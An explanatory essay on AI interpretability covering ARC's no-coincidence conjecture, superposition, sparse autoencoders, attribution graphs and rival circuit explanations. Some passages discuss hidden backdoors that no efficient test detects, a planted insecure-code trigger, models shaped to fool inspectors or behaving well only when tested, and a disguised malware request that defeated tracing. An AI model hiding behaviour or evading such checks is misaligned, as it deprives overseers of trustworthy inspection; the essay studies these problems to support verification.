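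ARC first tried a simpler coincidence, a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. But a verifier could test for that without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs, and many natural kinds of random circuit give a constant output. Sampling doesn't help test for P when n is large, because with n = 100, only one relevant input in 2^100 would be a counterexample.

### Why the verifier may make mistakes

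The figure of 99 per cent makes the conjecture much weaker than a claim about proofs. To see why, take any list of conditions on n bits and build a reversible circuit whose input has three n-bit blocks. If the first block meets the conditions, the circuit changes nothing. Otherwise, it flips every bit of the third block. An input that ends in n zeros then gives an output that ends in n zeros exactly when its first block meets the conditions. The circuit therefore has property P exactly when the conditions cannot all be met.

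If the verifier had to reject every circuit without P, any advice that made it accept would prove P. Every impossible list of conditions would then have a short proof of impossibility that a computer could check quickly. In other words, NP, the class of problems in which a computer can quickly check a "yes", would equal coNP, the class in which it can quickly check a "no". Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, so ARC allows the verifier to be wrong about a small fraction of random circuits.

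Some of these mistakes are probably unavoidable. For example, a circuit might leave the first ten bits unchanged and scramble the other twenty. Only the middle ten bits then matter, so we should expect one counterexample instead of 1,024, and about 37 per cent of such circuits will have none. There may be no further explanation for why a particular circuit has none. The verifier still has to accept that circuit on the basis that it leaves ten bits unchanged, so it will also accept similar circuits that do have a counterexample.

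ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by pure chance. If the conjecture were false for a good reason, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

### A version for neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose very wide neural networks with random weights as a closer test than random logic circuits, which are very different from neural networks. They worked out when a network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a coincidence among those outputs would not be surprising.

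The answer depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies. Dunbar and Aaronson use a standard approximation for wide networks to show that the outputs approach independence as layers are added exactly when this function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The function max(0, z), which the staircase network uses, does not meet this condition because it is never negative, so its average is above zero (about 0.4). According to their formula, a starting correlation of 0.5 between two inputs rises to 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two, and continues towards 1. If we subtract the average from the function, the correlation instead falls to 0.43 and then 0.36, and continues towards 0.

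They then restate the conjecture for networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. The new coincidence is that no input makes every output negative. This version seems to need a repair. Each input has a 1 in 2^n chance of making all n outputs negative, and there are 2^n inputs, so a random network should have one such input on average. If the outputs behave independently, about 37 per cent of random networks will have none. A verifier that accepts all of these cannot also reject 99 per cent of random networks. Networks with fewer outputs than inputs would probably avoid the problem, because we would then expect many such inputs.

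Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true, and they note that they have shown a weaker kind of independence than other researchers have proved for reversible circuits. They think that if ARC's conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. This seems too strong. The conjecture requires advice for every circuit with property P, so specially built circuits could refute it, and we would learn little from them about the circuits that training produces.

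### Explaining without proving

ARC has in mind what it calls a heuristic explanation. We start with an estimate that treats the parts of a system as unrelated, and revise it when someone points out a connection. For example, if each x in the formula (x1 and x2) and (x2 and x3) is independently true half the time, each bracket is true a quarter of the time. If the brackets were unrelated, the whole formula would be true 1/16 of the time. But x2 appears in both brackets, and taking this into account changes the estimate to 1/8, which is correct.

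A proof cannot make such an assumption. It has to allow for every way the parts might interact, including interactions that make no difference in practice, and these allowances add up. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this makes provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. For a small transformer that finds the largest number in a list, ARC's heuristic estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the lower bounds that other researchers had proved. However, a heuristic estimate can be badly wrong if nobody has noticed an important connection.

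Surprise accounting measures how good a heuristic explanation is by counting coincidences in bits. ARC, which also used this method on the ten-parameter network in AlgZoo, illustrates it with a logic circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates, and a final OR gate combines the two halves. The circuit outputs "true" on all 256 possible inputs.

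| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR, which gives "true" three-quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The explanation in the last row is complete, because the two patterns together make the bottom half the exact opposite of the top half, and one of two opposites is always true. The total in the third row is only slightly lower than in the second, so a person can be developing the right explanation for some time before its total falls much.

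Here the best explanation is a proof, but often it is not. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns any input into a string that looks random. ARC does not expect anyone to do better than treating that string as random, and under surprise accounting this would be a good explanation. Similarly, if a network had memorised a list of facts, that list would count as the explanation of the network, as long as no other explanation had a lower total.

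### Competing with random sampling

Researchers can't directly check the no-coincidence conjecture on a trained network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* therefore develops the comparison used for AlgZoo into a general claim, the *matching sampling principle*. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there should be an explanation whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the number of weights. Given the explanation, the estimator should do the following for any number N:

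- It estimates the network's average output in about the time it takes to run the network N times.
- Its average squared error is at most the variance of the network's output divided by N, which is what N random samples would achieve.
- It deduces this estimate mechanistically, from the network's structure.

An explanation could meet this requirement just by stating the answer, so ARC divides the input into two parts. The explanation must be written before the first part is chosen at random. The estimator must then give the average output for that first part as the second part varies.

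ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is never to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has twenty yes-or-no inputs, which allow 1,048,576 combinations, and its known structure suggests an average output of 0. If someone tests 100 combinations and gets 1 each time, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it keeps the estimate of 0 for every combination that hasn't been checked. It can give 1 only if someone supplies a reason why the other combinations also give 1. This strictness suits a verifier worried about a model that behaves well only when tested.

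ARC argues that even such a cautious method could keep up with sampling. For example, a circuit with 100 inputs might output 1 for 49 per cent of input combinations, when a simple heuristic estimate is 50 per cent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If a connection between gates causes the difference, the explanation can describe that connection. Alternatively, perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and 502 of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Nothing explains the number 502, but an estimator can use the fact that only ten inputs matter to run all 1,024 combinations, which takes less work than the sampling.

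Knowledge of structure helps most with rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating its probability directly would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knows that the failures are independent can estimate the probability of each one separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. In a second version of the principle, a program builds the explanation while the network trains, and takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the training time. If building the explanation took as long as the training, developers' costs would about double, which ARC considers worth paying to avoid a catastrophe.

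### Progress up to 2026

In 2025 ARC reported mechanistic methods that are competitive with sampling on several problems with random elements, such as estimating how often a random list of logical conditions holds. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* presents its main result since then, a method for wide random networks. The method describes the activations in each layer by summary statistics, such as their averages and how pairs of them vary together. It then uses these and the weights to calculate the statistics for the next layer, without running the network on any input.

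ARC proves that the method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width, for networks with polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, when the error is sufficiently small. In experiments on networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when it had four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the present code runs slower than the counts suggest.

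The results on rare events matter more for safety. With enough computing power for about 5,700 samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero when an event is rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The mechanistic method's typical error was under 30 per cent of the true probability even for events a hundred times rarer.

None of this yet explains a trained network. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. It has no solution for random recurrent networks, the design used in much of AlgZoo, and expects them to be much harder because they apply the same weights repeatedly.

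### Obstacles that ARC names

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's view, says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an explanation supplies the structure that an estimator needs. The researcher writes that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag". ARC also aims to detect when a model gives good-looking output for the wrong reasons, but that work is mostly on hold, and nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

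Real data raises a separate problem because some facts about it, such as how often people will ask a model for help with homework, have to come from observation and can't be found by studying the network's weights. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that it is hard to say which facts these are. If an explanation may take it as a brute fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", it is unclear why it may not also take it as a brute fact that the model always behaves well when asked. In comments on that post, ARC replied in 2026 that it now accepts brute facts only about the source of the data, and that everything that follows from computation alone needs an explanation. For example, it should be possible to deduce how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning without playing the games.

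Even if every explanation exists, finding them may be too hard. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says there is no simple intuitive reason to expect the search to be tractable, and calls this the natural candidate for the main technical risk. *Returning to ARC* points out that mathematicians working by hand have found thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them, so perhaps a training process that finds complicated behaviour can also find its explanation. This is some evidence, but mathematicians mostly work on patterns they can state briefly, and what a large network has learned may be nothing like that. ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance this will become clear within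 six to twelve months.

### Scrambled programs

Cryptography provides the strongest evidence that some explanations are out of reach. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can tell how by reading it. Most cryptographers believe that a powerful form, called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, is possible. If two programs of the same length give the same output on every input, no fast method can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. This holds even if one original is clear and the other is a tangle, or if they use quite different algorithms, and even for someone with full access to the obfuscated code.

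Neural networks are programs, so this applies to them too. ARC accepts that ordinary mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if someone scrambled a network's weights in this way. Dunbar and Aaronson cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide behaviour in a model so that no efficient test will detect it.

These results are consistent with the no-coincidence conjecture, which requires only that suitable advice exists. For a scrambled circuit, the advice could consist of the original circuit, an explanation of it, and the random choices used in the scrambling. The verifier could then repeat the scrambling and check that the result matches the scrambled circuit. Someone with only the scrambled circuit would have no feasible way to find this advice.

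ARC's response is to watch the network as it trains and record each piece of structure as it appears. The explanation would then contain whatever the network has learned, including facts nobody could extract from the finished weights.

### Whether training scrambles networks unaided

There seems to be no known case of ordinary training producing a cryptographically scrambled network, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. Scrambling is an exact procedure that someone carries out on purpose. Training makes many small changes that each tend to reduce error, so it is unlikely to pass through a half-finished scramble, which would usually not work at all. Even when researchers deliberately planted a trigger for insecure code, a linear probe could detect the trigger.

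This is not a proof, and a network can be very hard to explain even if nobody scrambled it, as with the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo. ARC also warns that training shapes a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, so it does not assume that a model's parts are harmless. The cryptographic results still apply in full to a developer or intruder who wants to hide something.

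ARC's plan offers less protection to someone who receives only a finished model. Its matching sampling principle does not require the estimator to check that an explanation is true. ARC considers a version that does, but this would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need a trillion times as much computation, which ARC doubts is feasible. An outside inspector who received a network and its explanation from the developer would therefore have to trust the developer's account of the training, or have watched the training herself.

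## Overlapping features and rival explanations in trained networks

People who receive only a finished network usually begin by looking for features in its activations. This is difficult because most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so their patterns of activation overlap. Researchers have built tools to separate these patterns, with partial success. Experiments on small networks also show that one network can have many incompatible explanations that all pass the same tests.

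### Why so many features fit

The activations of d neurons are d numbers, so we can treat them as the coordinates of a point in d dimensions. In the standard account, each feature has its own direction in this space, and the stronger the feature, the further the point moves in that direction. At most d directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular.

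The overlap of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. Suppose we choose N directions at random, giving every coordinate the same size and tossing a coin for its sign. The overlap of two such directions is the average of d random values, each 1 or −1. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this average is more than e away from 0 is at most 2 × exp(−d e²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs of directions, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than e is less than

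N² × exp(−d e²/2)

If N = exp(d e²/4), this expression equals 1. The expected number of bad pairs is then below 1, so at least one choice of N directions has no bad pairs.

A layer with 10,000 neurons therefore has room for at least exp(25), or about 70 billion, directions that overlap by no more than 0.1. The formula guarantees extra room only in wide layers. With 100 neurons, it guarantees only exp(0.25), or about 1.3, directions, which is fewer than the 100 perpendicular directions that always fit.

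A network may have room for a feature and still be unable to read it reliably. When several features are active at once, each slightly changes the readings of the others, which researchers call interference. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.01. If 100 features are active at full strength, their combined interference with the reading of any other feature is typically about 0.1, which is small compared with a real signal of 1. If 10,000 are active, the interference is about 1, too large to tell the signal from the noise. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

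The number of features a layer can hold also depends on the method used to read them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single set of weighted sums can recover every combination of active features only if the number of neurons is nearly the square of the number of features active at once. A method that searches for the sparsest combination needs a number of neurons roughly proportional to the number of active features.

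### Three features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze features into fewer neurons and then recover them. One arrangement that they found places three features at the corners of a triangle:

- feature 1 has the direction (1, 0)
- feature 2 has the direction (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3 has the direction (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching coordinate, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with 0.

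| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when only one feature is present, because the interference is negative and the last step removes it. When two features occur together, each is measured at half strength, and three together cancel out.

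Suppose each of the three features is present on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide on only about 0.7 per cent of inputs, whereas a network that did not store the third feature would miss it on 5 per cent. If each were present half the time, two or more would coincide on half of all inputs. Consistent with this, the trained networks stored only as many features as they had neurons when features were common. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them by letting them overlap.

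Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so someone who studied it alone would find it confusing. But polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, do not prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can also spread perpendicular features across several neurons, which makes the neurons look mixed even though the features do not overlap. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

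### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

In a real network, nobody knows the features or their directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to estimate them, by rewriting one layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The input is the list h of the layer's activations for one token.
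2. The autoencoder has many more units, called latents, than the layer has neurons. Each latent takes a weighted sum of h, adds an offset, and replaces a negative result with 0.
3. Each latent also has a direction of length 1. The output h′ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation.
4. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions over many tokens to reduce the loss.

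loss = |h − h′|² + λ × (sum of the latents' activations)

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations. The second penalises the use of many latents, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. After training, researchers look at the text on which a latent is most active and give the latent a label such as "mentions a dog".

A low loss does not guarantee that the latents match the network's features. In the triangle network, for example, suppose λ is 0.1 and features 1 and 2 are both present, so that the activations are 0.5 and 0.87.

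| How the autoencoder describes the activations | Error | Sum of latents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of feature 1 and half of feature 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 |
| All of feature 1 and all of feature 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| A separate latent for "1 and 2 together" | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

The second description is true, but the third has half its loss. With one extra latent for each pair of features and suitable offsets, the autoencoder could reconstruct every row of the earlier table perfectly while using at most one latent at a time. It would have six latents for three features. The latent for feature 1 would be active only when feature 1 occurred alone, so its label would be wrong whenever feature 1 occurred with feature 2 or 3.

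The same example shows how training runs can differ. If the autoencoder had room for only one extra latent, and all three pairs were equally common, each pair would be an equally good choice, so the random starting point would determine which latent the researchers found.

### What happens in language models

All these problems occur in practice. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, describes *feature absorption*, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases of a general one, leaving, for example, a latent for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. It also describes *feature splitting*, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completes with the word "during", and found no latent that was active on all twelve. The latents also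 became less general as the researchers used more of them.

Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues cite a perhaps more worrying result from Korznikov and colleagues, who constrained autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from random starting values. These autoencoders still scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, so a good score on those tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features of the network under study. The result doesn't show that the network lacks features, because the random directions were in the autoencoder, not the network.

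Ameisen and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Instead of reproducing a layer's activations, it takes what enters a layer and predicts what the layer and later ones will produce, so its latents can replace part of the model's computation. (It replaces the ordinary layers of neurons. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, stay as they are.) These are the results for their largest transcoders:

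| Model | Latents | Active for each token, on average | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

When the researchers ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its neurons, its most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. They left out prompts on which the original model gave one token a very high probability, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher. Errors in one layer also affect the next, which makes this a harder test than reconstructing one layer at a time.

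The error is larger on some inputs than on others. In one test, someone asked the model to write malware and disguised the request with misspellings and random capitals. The model refused, but the researchers could not trace why, because nearly everything the method recorded on the disguised words was error. They note that a transcoder is likely to do badly on text unlike its training data. This gap matters for safety checks because people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write unusual prompts.

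### Attribution graphs

Researchers can use the transcoder to draw an attribution graph, which shows how a model arrived at one output for one prompt. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents and the possible outputs, and the links show how strongly each node influenced others. Whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct appears as "error nodes", which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues could typically remove 90 per cent of the nodes while losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

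Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas included a "Texas" step. To test it, they intervened in the model itself, suppressing the "Texas" latents and activating "California" ones taken from a similar prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the model uses this step.

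The people who built the method estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

A failure to find latents is hard to interpret. The researchers examined rhyming poems written by the model. In about half of the poems, they found latents for the rhyme word active before the line began, which suggests that the model had planned the word. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no latents for the planned words.

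The graphs also leave out how the model determines which earlier tokens to draw on. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how it had recognised 1945 as correct. Because of gaps like these, Lindsey and colleagues warn that the present method might well miss a computation that matters for safety. They think that finding nothing wrong with a model this way should reduce our suspicion only modestly.

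*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports more recent scores for a modified transcoder, averaged over 100 prompts. About 90 per cent of the influence arriving at a node came from sources other than error nodes, with more weight given to the nodes that mattered most to the output. But only 62 per cent of the influence running from the prompt to the output avoided error nodes all the way. The second figure is lower because gaps accumulate along a path. If 90 per cent of the influence is explained at each step, for example, only 59 per cent remains after five steps. Ameisen and colleagues gave scores of 80 and 61 per cent, but for only one example graph, so the two sets of figures cannot show how much the method has improved. Neither score measures how often a person learns something from a graph, so neither updates the figure of a quarter.

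An explanation of one prompt may not apply to the next, so a verifier would prefer a map of the whole model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider superposition a central obstacle to making one. When two features overlap, the weights appear to connect them even if the network has no use for the connection. In the triangle network, the weights link features 1 and 2 with a strength of −0.5 only because three directions share two dimensions. A map of all the weights would contain a huge number of such links among the useful ones. Olah and colleagues say they studied single prompts mainly to avoid this problem.

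### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Better reconstruction would reduce these gaps but would not settle which explanation is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. Their main example has two inputs (A and B), two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to output 1 when exactly one input is 1, which is the rule the staircase light follows when the maintenance signal is off. They then searched for explanations in the two ways researchers normally use.

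One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts do. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible sub-network by removing the rest of the network, and found 85 that still gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for a logical role, such as "A or B", for every neuron in each circuit.

A single neuron can often have several roles. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.3 when only A is 1, 0.5 when only B is 1, and 1.2 when both are 1. To describe the neuron in terms of logic, we have to decide which activations count as "on". With a threshold of 0.1, the neuron computes "A or B". With a threshold of 0.4, it copies B, and with a threshold of 1, it computes "A and B". Méloux and colleagues accepted a set of roles only if each neuron's role followed from the roles of the neurons that feed into it. They still found an average of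 535.8 acceptable readings for each circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. To test a match, researchers change the neurons' activations and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms:

- at least one input is 1, and it is not the case that both are
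- A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0

They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. By this test, the network uses both algorithms, each in several places.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches with algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, though the effect levelled off after four tasks.

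They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for real models. The main network has only four basic inputs, so the tests can rule out very few readings, and many of the readings may be minor variants of one another. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

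### Mappings that do the work themselves

Matching an algorithm to a network requires a mapping, a rule for translating the network's activations into the algorithm's intermediate values. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, sufficiently flexible mappings can align almost any algorithm with almost any network.

A simple case shows how this can happen. If a layer's activations are different for every input, they identify the input. Someone can therefore design a mapping that recognises the input from the activations, runs the chosen algorithm on it, and gives whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires. The match is perfect, but the algorithm is in the mapping and may have nothing to do with the network. (A proper test also changes the activations, and a flexible enough mapping can allow for that too.)

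The obvious remedy is to allow only simple mappings, such as ones that read each value from a single direction. This makes a match much more informative, but it assumes that networks represent features as directions. Elhage and colleagues think they mostly do, because networks consist largely of linear operations, which can read directions easily. They present this as a well-supported hypothesis. Researchers who allowed only simple mappings would miss any features that a network stored differently.

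### Circuits that change with the examples

To find a circuit, researchers need examples of the behaviour they want to explain, such as photographs of crocodiles. The choice of examples can change which circuit they find. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which the circuit for a behaviour changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts.

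Their remedy is to keep only the parts that survive such changes. In their main experiments on images, they make 1,000 versions of the set of examples, each time giving every example a 60 per cent chance of being deleted. They run an existing circuit-finding method on each version and keep a component only if they can be confident that the method would select it more than 95 per cent of the time. They prove that the selected components would stay the same, with 99.9 per cent confidence, if someone added, removed or replaced one example. With larger sets of examples, the guarantee can cover up to 59 changes.

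The certified circuits were smaller than the ordinary ones and usually scored higher. On standard photographs, ordinary circuits kept 70 per cent of a vision network's components and were right 83 per cent of the time. Certified circuits kept 34 per cent and were right 95 per cent of the time. On three tasks for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, both kinds were perfectly accurate, but the certified circuits had 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections.

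For vision networks, however, the high scores are weak evidence that the circuits explain the network. On one set of difficult photographs, the whole network was right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits 94 per cent, so the circuits disagreed with the network on at least 87 per cent of them. Each circuit was also tested only on pictures of the class it was meant to recognise, so a circuit that labelled every picture a crocodile would have had a perfect score on crocodiles.

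A stable circuit can also leave out what an inspector most needs to know. In the circuit for digital watches, the method discarded neurons that respond to hands and wrists, which Anani and colleagues call spurious cues. But if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, that is part of how it works and may explain future mistakes.

### Whether the gaps and the rivals matter

One reply is that the tools are young and will keep improving, as they already have. On one prompt, replacing per-layer transcoders with a cross-layer transcoder raised the share of influence that avoided error nodes from 37 to 61 per cent. Adding latents also reduces reconstruction error, though with diminishing returns. Other researchers hope to avoid part of the problem by training models with sparse internal connections from the start.

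But a smaller error does not always mean a more faithful explanation. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the activations in a replacement model and in the model it imitates, then compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but increasingly different after that, and larger transcoders showed signs of doing slightly worse. They also point out that a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different computation from the model's, and could fail on unfamiliar inputs. On a smaller scale, the triangle network's six-latent autoencoder achieves a perfect reconstruction with the wrong features.

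A different reply is that rival explanations are harmless if they make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, named after Lagrange and Hamilton, which describe the world in different terms and predict the same experiments. Nobody needs to choose between them to build a bridge. Similarly, if two explanations of a network agree on every input, someone who cares only about its outputs can use either. (Someone who wants to edit the network may still have to choose, because the rivals can disagree about what removing a neuron will do.)

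This reply fails when the rival explanations are known to agree only on the inputs people have tried. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request in a test. It may recognise dangerous requests, or it may recognise words that are common in them. Both explanations fit the test results, but they predict opposite responses to a dangerous request in innocent language. Real methods can have this problem too. Anani and colleagues cite 2024 work by Friedman and colleagues, which found that explanations can appear faithful on the data used to find them and then fail to generalise.

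A verifier sometimes doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because all the explanations that fit the evidence imply that the model meets its specification. If they disagree about that, she can look for an input on which their predictions differ and run the model on it. Both strategies require a list of the rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues could make one for a network with six hidden neurons, but even finding the smallest circuit in a large network is probably intractable in the worst case, and listing all the working circuits is harder still.

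The inspector of the staircase light could have ruled out the one-switch rule with one more test, but she would have had to think of the exception first.

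## When a system uses concepts that people lack

The staircase inspector missed an exception that she would have understood at once, because switches and signals are familiar to her. An AI system might instead rely on a concept that no person has, and she might not understand even a correct description of its behaviour. Researchers often call such concepts alien. If capable systems use them and people cannot learn them, the case that some systems are permanently beyond human understanding would be much stronger.

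### Olah's curve

Chris Olah once drew a curve of how easy AI models are to interpret as they become more powerful. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, after long discussions with Olah but in his own words. The curve has four stretches:

- The simplest models are easy to read. In linear regression, each coefficient shows how much one input counts.
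- Somewhat stronger models are hard to read. They lack the capacity to represent the right concepts, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly fit.
- Models approaching human ability form clear concepts that resemble people's.
- Models beyond human ability form concepts that are still clear, but alien.

In a comment on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah later wrote that he had made the graph for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. His evidence was informal and came from vision models. A network that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard to understand if it has one. AlexNet, a larger network that classifies photographs, is noticeably easier to understand than the digit network with a hidden layer, and its successor InceptionV1 is easier still. Olah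 suggests several possible reasons besides confused concepts. For example, the less readable networks may have memorised quirks of their training data or stored more features in superposition.

Language models don't seem to follow the early part of the curve. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, points out in the same discussion that tiny transformers are fairly easy to interpret and large ones are harder, which is the opposite of what Olah saw in vision. It is hard to explain this by saying that today's language models are still in the confused stretch, because they already outperform most people at many tasks.

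Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether concepts get clearer as models and their training datasets grow. They compared nine vision models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, most trained on about a million images and some on 400 million. For each of 767 units, people saw nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then guessed which of two new images activates it more. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. With real photographs as examples, people scored about 80 per cent for every model, but much less when the two new images had less extreme activations. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, and the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret.

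GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the last of Olah's examples. The experiment is therefore consistent with his examples but suggests that the improvement did not continue. But it tested only single units, so it would have missed a clear concept spread across many of them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess systems have been better than people for decades. One of them, AlphaZero, learned without seeing a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be predicted from its activations. A system can therefore surpass people and still share many of their concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

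The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so they searched for directions that distinguish the continuation it chooses from those it rejects. Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 5 at the first step of the chosen continuation, and 3 and 4 at the second. In a rejected continuation, they have 1 and 5, then 1 and 6. A direction that counts only the first neuron gives 2 and 3 for the chosen continuation and 1 and 1 for the rejected one, so it may represent something that AlphaZero chooses moves to increase. For each concept, the method found the direction with the smallest total weight that passes this comparison at every step. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where a stronger and a slightly weaker version of it chose different moves.

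Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. A comparison student, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

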